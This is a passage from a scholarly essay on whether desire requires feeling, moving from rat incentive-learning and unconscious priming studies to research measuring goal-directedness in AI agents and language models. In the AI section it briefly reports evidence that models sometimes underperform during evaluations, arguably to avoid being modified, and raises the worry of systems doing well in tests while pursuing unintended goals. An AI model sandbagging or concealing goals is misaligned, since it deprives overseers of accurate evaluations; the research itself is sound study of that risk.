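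Searle's position is also a reason for caution about what the experiments prove. He can agree with Freud that some human desires are unconscious and still deny that a creature without any consciousness could desire anything. And feeling might help rats acquire their desires even if other creatures acquire theirs without it.

### Tasting the food again

On a visit to Sicily, Anthony Dickinson found that watermelon quenched his thirst well, and was later ill after drinking too much wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon. He didn't learn that it now disgusted him until he tasted it. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine called this process *incentive learning*. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* traces a theory to these "gustatory Italian misadventures".

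Balleine tested it on rats in 1992. *Animal emotion* gives the design:

1. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never met before, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution.
2. Some rats later received the food while they were hungry, away from the lever. Others did not.
3. Balleine then made rats hungry and let them press the lever, which no longer produced anything.

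Hungry rats pressed a lever for a new food more than fed rats did, but only if they had eaten that food before while hungry. Hunger alone did not raise the value of the food they were working for, although it presumably made them want to eat.

A different experiment used two actions, so that a general increase in energy could not explain the result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

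Dickinson and Balleine concluded that a rat's planning system learns what food is worth through feeling. The system represents the fact that pressing a lever brings pellets, but hunger cannot directly change the value it assigns to them. When the hungry rat eats a pellet, it enjoys it more than before, and this experience raises that value. On this theory, a rat that could not feel pleasure or disgust might know how to get every available food but have no reason to choose any of them.

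A drug experiment supports the theory. In 1995 Balleine, Claire Garner and Dickinson let rats consume two rewards and then made them ill. The rats then tasted one reward again under a drug that prevents nausea, and the other without the drug. Later they worked more for the reward they had retasted under the drug. So a reward seems to have lost its value when the rats tasted it again and felt sick, not when they first became ill after consuming it.

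However, the drug acts on the whole bodily process of nausea, and the feeling may be only part of that process. Any signal that tasting produces in the brain could carry the new value, whether or not the rat feels it. One can also describe incentive learning without mentioning feeling, by saying that the rat learns a fact, that this food is good when one is hungry, and can learn it only by tasting the food. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* adds that when animals discover how nourishing a food is, their pleasure in its taste changes much less than theorists had expected. Pleasure may therefore carry only some of the information.

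Researchers have also checked whether the animal gets used to being hungry in the test box. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes mice that drank sugar solution while hungry, either in the box or at home, and others that got no solution. Each group had at most eleven mice, and the differences in pressing either barely reached or just missed the usual threshold of significance. The study links the updating of value to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This identifies part of the mechanism but does not show whether the mouse has to feel anything.

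The value an animal places on something can sometimes change without the animal tasting it again. In experiments on salt, rats learned to avoid a metal stick that slid out of the wall just before a spray of intensely salty water, which they hated. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that produce a severe need for salt. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the rats almost instantly went to the stick and gnawed it, although no salt came with it and they had never tasted salt while in that state of need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports similar results with sour and bitter flavours that had once accompanied salt.

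Dickinson and Balleine can accept this result because their theory is about acts that are a means to something, like lever pressing. Gnawing a stick is not a means of getting salt, and resembles the chicks' run towards food that kept moving away. But the salt experiments show that a bodily need can change the value of something absent without any new experience of it, so a nervous system can link need to value directly. If rats' planning systems rely on tasting, that is because of how rats evolved, and a differently built animal might plan without it.

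### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge, an American neuroscientist, distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", which pleasure theories of desire treat as one thing. He measures "liking" by how rats react to tastes, since they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids. He and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Such rats will starve beside a full dish, but they reacted normally when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, and not pleasure. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus has the opposite effect on some rats, which eat greedily but don't react to the food as if it tasted any better.

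This is strong evidence against the theory that an animal wants food only to the extent that it enjoys it, but much weaker evidence that wanting can be unfelt. People with addictions often crave a drug they no longer enjoy, and that craving is clearly conscious. The rats that ate greedily might have felt a craving too.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense, which he says involves both an idea of the goal and a conscious feeling. "Wanting" need not involve such an idea. It attaches to a cue, such as the stick that came with the salt, and the rat may gnaw the cue without aiming at anything beyond it. If so, an unfelt "want" might also lack the content of a desire, and a defender of Locke could reasonably refuse to call it a desire.

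"Liking" has the same ambiguity. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported in 1978 that rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgery disconnects the brainstem from everything above it. This could mean that the brainstem enjoys sugar, as Pflüger would have said, or that the reaction is not a reliable sign of felt pleasure. By putting the word in quotation marks, Berridge can study the reaction without deciding between these interpretations.

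A 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues comes closer to showing an unfelt want. Men with a history of heroin use could earn injections by pressing a lever many times. They worked for a very small dose of morphine but not for salt water, though they rated the two as no different. Some effect of the morphine that they could not report kept them pressing. But they knew they were working for an injection, and their ratings of its effects don't show whether they felt an urge to press.

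### Faces and coins that nobody sees

Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) tried to influence what people wanted without changing how they felt. Small groups of student volunteers judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for about a sixtieth of a second, too briefly to notice. In one experiment the volunteers then poured themselves a fruit drink from a jug. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but the faces made little difference to people who were not thirsty. In another experiment the volunteers took a sip and rated the drink. After happy faces, thirsty people wanted more of it and would pay more for it. The volunteers reported no change in mood.

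The thirsty volunteers knew that they were thirsty and what was in the jug. In the second experiment they also reported how much they wanted the drink, so the desire was conscious, but they were unaware of something that had made it stronger. *The Addict in Us all* describes how Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers paired words for an activity with pleasant words, showing the activity words too briefly for people to notice them. People then reported wanting to do the activity more, so they too were aware of the desire but not of its cause.

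Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, measured effort instead of asking people what they wanted. They scanned eighteen people's brains while each did 270 trials of squeezing a grip. On each trial, a picture of a pound or penny coin appeared between two masking images for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. Participants believed that the harder they squeezed, the larger the fraction of the coin they would keep, but everyone received £30.

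People squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies whether the coin appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. They could see the coin at 100 milliseconds. At the two shorter durations, they reported seeing it on only about 5 per cent of trials, and at 17 milliseconds none of the eighteen participants could guess which coin it was better than chance. The ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that helps to turn expected rewards into action, responded more to pounds than to pennies at 50 and 100 milliseconds, but showed no detectable difference at 17.

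The result at 50 milliseconds is less secure than it seems, because twelve of the eighteen people could guess the coin better than chance. Pessiglione and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where a person's guesses were at chance, and still found more force and more activity in the pallidum. But their guessing test had just 60 trials per duration. By the usual standard, someone who was right 37 times out of 60 (62 per cent) would still count as guessing. Selecting low scorers on such a short test therefore includes some people who saw a little but were unlucky. This worry applies less to the 17-millisecond trials, where no selection was needed and people were right about half the time on average.

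If the result is sound, an unseen reward can change how hard someone pursues a goal, but the experiment does not show that anyone had a goal without being aware of it. The subjects had read in their instructions that squeezing more would win more money, and they saw a running total after every trial. They consciously wanted money and knew how to get it, but they didn't know how much was at stake each time.

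The next year, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) that people learned to prefer masked symbols that led to winning money over symbols that led to losing it, although they could not see which was which. If so, people formed a new preference without being able to identify what they preferred. But when Lina Skora and colleagues looked for such learning in 2021, they found it only when people were aware of the symbols.

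### Goals from a word puzzle

*The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) made the bolder claim that goals can both start and guide behaviour outside awareness. In its first experiment, 78 people did a word-search puzzle. One group's puzzle contained words such as *win*, *succeed* and *strive*, while the other's contained neutral words such as *carpet* and *river*. The first group then found more words in further puzzles. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

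Other experiments in the series looked for signs of purpose that McDougall or Tolman would have recognised. The effect grew after a five-minute delay, whereas the effect of merely reading a word should fade. People who had read the achievement words were also more likely to continue after a signal to stop, and to return to a puzzle after an interruption. Bargh and Morsella wrote in *The Unconscious Mind* (2008) that the unconscious is not identifiably less flexible or deliberative than the conscious mind.

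Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the word-search experiment with 98 people. Each person drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter could not know which kind it was. Those with achievement words found an average of 17.8 of 30 words, and those with neutral words found 19.4. A second attempt, with 66 people, added a five-minute delay in which they drew a family tree. The two groups averaged 19.28 and 19.29 words.

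If the real effect was as large as the original one, the two experiments had a 93 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, so they do not rule out a small one. Harris and colleagues noted that the original study apparently used only one puzzle for each group. If the words in the achievement puzzle lay along the same diagonals as those in the later puzzles, people would have learned a useful habit from it, whatever the words meant. John Bargh suggested in turn that it might matter whether the experimenter stayed in the room.

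Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are more favourable. Weingarten and colleagues (2015) pooled 133 studies in which people came across words related to an action or goal and found an average effect of about 0.35. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and found an effect of 0.37, which changed little when they adjusted for unpublished failures. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) found an effect of 0.44 for achievement goals, based on 43 effects.

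A pooled average depends on which studies are included, and critics doubt that statistical adjustments can make up for experiments that nobody published. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) raised this complaint about workplace experiments. The 2023 update does not resolve it, because the three studies it added all took place in laboratories and measured performance within minutes. In 2018, 23 laboratories reported the results of jointly repeating a related experiment with nearly 4,500 people. Those who had thought about professors scored 0.14 percentage points higher on general-knowledge questions than those who had thought about football hooligans.

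The question remains unsettled. A review from November 2025, *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation*, still treats it as established that unconscious goal pursuit makes people grip harder, relying on work such as Takarada and Nozaki's *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (2018). Researchers who test unconscious perception have become stricter. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) showed 25 people pairs of objects that they could not consciously see. They took 1,415 milliseconds to respond to a later pair when the hidden pair matched it in being related or unrelated, and 1,414 when it did not. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (August 2026) trained six people thoroughly on hidden arrows and directly compared how well they could identify the arrows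 with how much the arrows affected their responses. Three of the six showed signs of unconscious influence. This makes simple unconscious effects believable, such as an arrow speeding up a key press, but it is not enough to show that people can have an unconscious ambition to succeed.

Even a perfect replication of Bargh's experiment would leave it unclear what was unconscious. The achievement words were in plain view, and the experimenter had told everyone to find as many words as possible. Participants therefore already had a conscious goal of doing well, but they did not realise that an earlier puzzle had strengthened it.

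### Creatures that feel nothing

There are better reasons than these experiments to believe that some human desires are unconscious. People like Russell's jilted traveller, who thinks he wants to see the East, are familiar from everyday life. But he need only be unaware of what he desires, since he feels his restlessness keenly. A desire with no feeling at all is harder to document, because someone who reports no feeling may have had one and forgotten it.

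None of these studies tests whether a creature without consciousness could have desires. Every person in them was awake and had conscious wants, and most researchers suppose that rats feel something. A direct test would require an animal that adjusts its behaviour to the value of absent food, and general agreement that the animal feels nothing. Such agreement would be hard to reach, as the frog dispute shows.

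Dickinson and Balleine's theory predicts that if an animal's planning system works like a rat's and depends on feeling, abolishing the feeling should leave the animal unable to revalue what it works for, although it would still know how to get it. Nobody yet knows how to abolish only the feeling. An animal whose hunger reached its planning system directly, as the need for salt seems to reach whatever makes rats approach the stick, could revalue its food without a feeling. If that animal had states whose function was to get it food, Millikan would say that it wanted food, while Locke would say that it only behaved as if it did.

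## Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour

Hardly anyone thinks that a program steering a simulated mouse around a grid feels anything, so researchers can ask whether it has goals without first settling whether a desire must be felt. Such programs also suit a behaviourist better than rats do, because an experimenter can record every move and rerun the program from the same position any number of times. Much of the recent interest comes from work on safety, because an AI system might do well in tests while aiming at something its makers never intended, and they want to find out before they rely on it.

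### Every behaviour maximises something

A *policy* is the rule, possibly involving chance, that an artificial agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent is supposed to favour more. A plausible first definition is that an agent has goals if its policy maximises some utility function.

People are tempted to infer that artificial agents have goals partly because of what decision theorists call *coherence arguments*. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. It ends up with a cherry again, but has lost three pennies. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind acts as if it were maximising the average utility it can expect. Some readers concluded that any sufficiently advanced AI would therefore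 pursue goals.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows why this does not follow. Take any policy at all, write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Any policy maximises a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the policy does at each step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 for twitching. Even an agent that keeps swapping fruit in a circle maximises one, if we suppose that it values going round in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories, since an agent could always have a utility function that ranks what it actually did above everything else. Saying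 that an agent acts as if it were maximising something therefore excludes no behaviour. Dennett's example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is has the same defect, because we choose the desire afterwards to fit the behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. Developers usually train AI systems by grading results, so a system that wasted time on circular trades would get low grades and training would change it. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have goals, but it relies on a premise about how people train them, and we still need to define what it means for a particular system to have a goal.

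*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but suggests that for a system to count as goal-directed, it must also be a good idea to model it as a maximiser. One way to make this precise is to limit what the utility function can depend on, so that a mouse's utility function, for example, could depend on where the cheese ends up but not on how the mouse moves its legs. Another is to penalise complicated utility functions. Laurent Orseau and colleagues did this in 2018 by giving them a lower prior probability when comparing the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a mere device. In either case, the supposed goal must also predict the behaviour better than some rival hypothesis.

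### Prediction compared with chance

The current approach begins with *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. The formula measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves one way or the other. Suppose that its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The calculation goes like this:

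1. Consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve here, from never getting the cheese to always getting it.
2. For each of these, construct a model mouse that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. Including all levels of success allows for a clumsy mouse that wants cheese, and the randomness avoids adding assumptions about how it behaves.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts what the real one does.
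4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every option the same probability.

They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, since entropy is a measure of randomness. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is the option the real agent takes, *s* is what it can observe, *n* is the number of options, and *q* is the probability that the model agent would take the same option. The sum is over all the agent's decisions, E is the average over what the real agent does, and max means we use the model agent that gives the highest result.

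Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model mouse does so with probability 0.9 too. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½

= −0.137 − 0.332 + 1

= 0.53

A more confident model would do worse. If we predicted the cheese with probability 0.99, we would gain a little on nine moves out of ten but lose a lot on the tenth, and the score would fall to 0.32. Other mice score as follows:

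| Moves towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues work out the 80 per cent case themselves and get 0.19, because they use natural logarithms, in which the maximum is 0.69.)

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. No assumption about how much it wants cheese predicts its turns better than a coin toss, so its score with respect to cheese is zero. Regular behaviour is therefore not enough for a positive score, and an observer needs to see how the mouse behaves when the cheese is in different places, as Braithwaite and Sommerhoff would have expected.

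The score has other sensible properties. Doubling every utility does not change it, since only comparisons between utilities matter. An agent that faces ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits, because a longer series of successes is better evidence that they are not accidental. An agent always scores zero with respect to anything it cannot affect. More oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be accidental, and they note that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance.

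### Narrower goals and nearer goals

If the agent's goal is unknown, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts its behaviour. But the triviality problem returns unless we exclude utility functions that depend on the agent's own actions. An agent whose policy involves no chance gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, whatever they are. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces.

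Excluding actions still leaves many candidate goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff. A wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they mixed more random moves into the agent's policy, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero, as expected. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and gave the agent the best policy for each target. Its score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because a larger target is easier to reach. But when they searched for the most predictive utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its movements better than the one it was optimising.

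A theorem in the same paper shows that if a decision affects a result only through some intermediate state, the decision scores at least as high with respect to that state as with respect to the result. If the rat's turns affect whether it eats only by determining which corner it reaches, for example, the rat must appear at least as directed at the corner as at the food. This may help safety researchers, because an agent directed at a result next week will already appear directed at the intermediate state it affects tomorrow. But it raises a similar difficulty for anyone trying to identify the agent's final goal, since in such cases the score for the end can never exceed the score for the means.

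Moving the food to another corner would separate the two, but the score describes behaviour only in the environment where it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change. They recommend treating the score as evidence about goals, so a low score does not prove that an agent has none.

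### Ability and willingness

A weak chess player who badly wants to win will still lose to a bored grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from what they call willingness, by which they mean how fully a system uses the abilities it has. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a text, and developers can set it to work on tasks by giving it written instructions. The definition compares three levels of performance:

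goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

Suppose that random stacking produces towers of 15 centimetres on average, and that a model builds towers of 17 centimetres when it could build towers of 18 using its full ability. Its score is 2/3. A less able model that could reach only 17 centimetres would score 1 for the same towers.

The hard part is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that can be divided into simpler ones. In one, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing how high each block is. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the height. For a ten-centimetre block, that is about a centimetre, but averaging 25 measurements reduces the typical error to about two millimetres. The researchers first asked each model just to estimate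 the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it had estimated to be highest. The simulation showed how well the model could be expected to perform if it measured as carefully while building as it did when measuring was its only task.

Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the earlier ones.

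Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

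The results also support the distinction between ability and willingness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they had to plan first, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. That order also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and Tolman treated such persistence as a mark of purpose. In one experiment, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

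It is less clear that a low score shows a lack of purpose. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that goal effectively, as a tired rat may stop running to rest. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They also have to assume that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones, because a model that held back equally on both would seem to have little ability and to be using all of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models do sometimes underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid being modified. Its own behavioural tests vary a grid without making it harder and give the agent several goals, and it also examines the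 model's internal activity.

Lawyers need a cruder measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess AI agents, describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test grades a system's purpose by how well the system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. A system that merely reacts is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is at level 2. The grade depends on which goal the examiner has in mind, since an assistant that abandons its task whenever a user asks may have been steadily pursuing the goal of doing what users ask.

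### What an agent would do somewhere new

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that we may be unable to predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, even if we know what it wants and have unlimited records of what it does and what happens as a result. They assume that the agent has a model of how the world works, chooses whatever is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where we observe it.

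Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make patients well. There are five equally common types of patient. Two types have blood pressure at a certain level, and of these, A cures one and B cures both. Overall, A cures 40 per cent of patients and B cures 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to treatment at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that B would cure two of them and A none, or that A would cure all three and B none. Either belief fits everything the AI has done so far.

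| | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, on the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, on the second belief | 80% | 40% |

The AI will prescribe B if it holds the first belief and A if it holds the second, and no amount of further data about the old patients will show which belief it holds.

This resembles the case of the man who throws a bucket of liquid on a fire, whose behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire, except that here we know the desire and still cannot infer the belief. We can, however, limit what the AI believes about treatment B's advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, since its beliefs about the unseen cases cannot be more extreme than "all cured" or "none cured". Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which such limits rule out a decision, and these depend largely on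 how common the new situation was in the old data. Suppose that nine patients in ten already had the blood pressure in question, and that B cured 70 per cent of them and A cured 40 per cent. Even on the beliefs least favourable to B, it would cure 63 per cent of all patients on the new drug and A only 46 per cent, so we could be sure that the AI would prescribe B.

Observing the agent in several environments further narrows the range of goals it could have. We can't rule out any goals if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what.

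Prediction is harder still if we may be wrong about the AI's desire. The AI may be maximising health by its own definition, which usually but not always agrees with the doctors'. If we know nothing about how the two definitions are related, we cannot infer from its behaviour what it will do in the new circumstances. We can set limits again if we know that the AI counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients whom doctors consider healthy, but B's possible disadvantage rises from 40 points to 64.

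Even in the familiar environment, an AI's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. For example, we might call an AI's decision fair if the AI believes that the outcome would have been equally good if the same person had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observed behaviour can't rule out that the AI believes this, or show that it even comes close to believing it.

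These theorems limit what we can learn from an agent's past behaviour. A behaviourist like Braithwaite, who defined purpose by what a system would do in other circumstances, can accept all of them. On his view, AIs with different beliefs differ because they would prescribe different treatments if doctors gave patients the drug. He only has to admit that we may need to try the drug to find out which belief an AI has, and this test is unsafe when a mistake could kill someone.

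### No cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They consider a mouse searching for cheese where there is none. Every strategy is equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from an optimal search. They argue that if having a goal means behaving as the goal requires, then every outcome an agent cannot influence counts as one of its goals.

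MacDermott and colleagues can reply with their result that an agent scores zero for anything it cannot affect, since the mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese that does not exist. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true but not very damaging, because matching the highest possible score does not make a behaviour directed at the cheese when that score is zero.

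One problem with this reply is that a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero, yet it seems to have a goal. Scheffler's cat example raises the same missing-goal problem. A proponent can say that a single empty grid provides no evidence either way, and put cheese in the grid on some days to see whether the mouse goes to it. This test works for cheese, but it wouldn't help with Hobbes's attempts to square the circle, because he could never have succeeded.

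Two variations on the example are less troubling. A stone cannot move, so its behaviour is also as good as it could be, but MEG again gives it zero. (On the definition that allows for ability, the stone's best performance equals random performance, so the score is 0 divided by 0, which seems appropriate.) In the other case, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse affects the result depends on the formalisation. But if utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, the formula gives zero, because supposing that it wants to fall in does not help us predict which way it will turn.

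Their objection about the grain of goals is harder to answer. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any piece of that kind, any kind of cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It may also want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The multiple-goal problem is how to tell which of two goals an agent is pursuing when one adds a condition to the other. It affects the measure in practice, since in the experiments with the enlarged target, a goal narrower than the real one predicted the agent's moves better than the real goal did.

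As with the rat, an experimenter can separate the results, here by offering another kind of cheese or making the mouse wait, and calculate the score for each. But she can test only the alternatives that someone has thought of. Listing them is merely tedious for a simulated mouse, whereas the list for a system that writes software and sends emails may omit the goal that matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard also introduce a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they may be competing for the cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The causal models behind MEG don't allow circular influence, and methods that do allow it require calculations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

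Part of the circularity disappears if we keep track of time, because a mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. A proponent could also treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's surroundings, like the wind in the simulated cliff world. That would give a score, but the score might change as soon as the second mouse learned something new. Goals are therefore difficult to measure when several agents interact, and a score obtained for one agent alone may be a poor guide in that setting, but both mice may still be pursuing the cheese.

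Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such methods measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They point out that anyone who follows Dennett should expect this, since he allows that several interpretations of an agent may be equally good. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assigning them goals.

The score depends on which utility function we consider, which results we include, and where we observe the agent. Once we have fixed these, two people who calculate the score correctly will get the same number, and it may not be the one they expected. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. But the comparison with speed gives no reason to choose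 one frame over another. The road is the obvious choice for a car, but when nobody knows an AI system's goals, an observer who has only its behaviour must guess which results to measure.

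## Looking for goals inside artificial agents

Researchers can study more than an artificial agent's behaviour, because the inside of an artificial neural network is much easier to examine than the inside of a brain. The network consists of layers of simple units, each active to some degree. A researcher can record the activity of every unit, change it, and run the network again from the same point. If having a goal requires an inner state that represents the goal, such a state should be easier to find in a network than in a rat.

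Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding a system's concepts is not enough to identify its goals. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition doesn't establish that it is a goal. A system may represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it aims to cause one, and only the second representation is directive, even though the content is the same.

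Chalmers would like a *thought log*, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other such states. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Nobody can produce such a log yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

Chalmers sorts the evidence for what a state represents into two kinds. *Information* is what the state correlates with, and *use* is what it makes the system do. A probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's activity, relies on information. To train a probe to detect a black piece on a certain square, a researcher must know which boards have one there. A researcher usually has nothing similar to check a probe for goals against, because the agent's goals are what the researcher is trying to find out. Chalmers therefore thinks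 that probing works for states like beliefs but doesn't obviously extend to goals.

### A map of the grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and eight colleagues applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. They gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and reasoned briefly in writing before each move. It could see the whole grid, so it had nothing to explore or remember.

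The model made the best possible move 97.3 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares across and 78.7 per cent of the time on grids 15 across. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference.

A key affected the model's behaviour more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the key in about two thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, it picks up the key out of habit, like a man who drives to his old office, although it might also want keys for their own sake.

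The probes read activity from the last few positions of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole grid but before it began to reason. From this activity and a square's coordinates, each probe predicted what was on the square. A non-linear probe, which can combine activity levels in complicated ways, was right about 70 per cent of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, while a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity levels, reached 39.1 per cent. So the model carries a map of the grid, but in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly. Even the non-linear probe, which usually found the goal, also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal and was poor at finding walls.

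A model with an inaccurate map could make a wrong move that would be right if the map were accurate, much as a rat runs to an empty box because it represents food there. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map, though this ranged from 37.4 to 88.4 per cent depending on the number of walls. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

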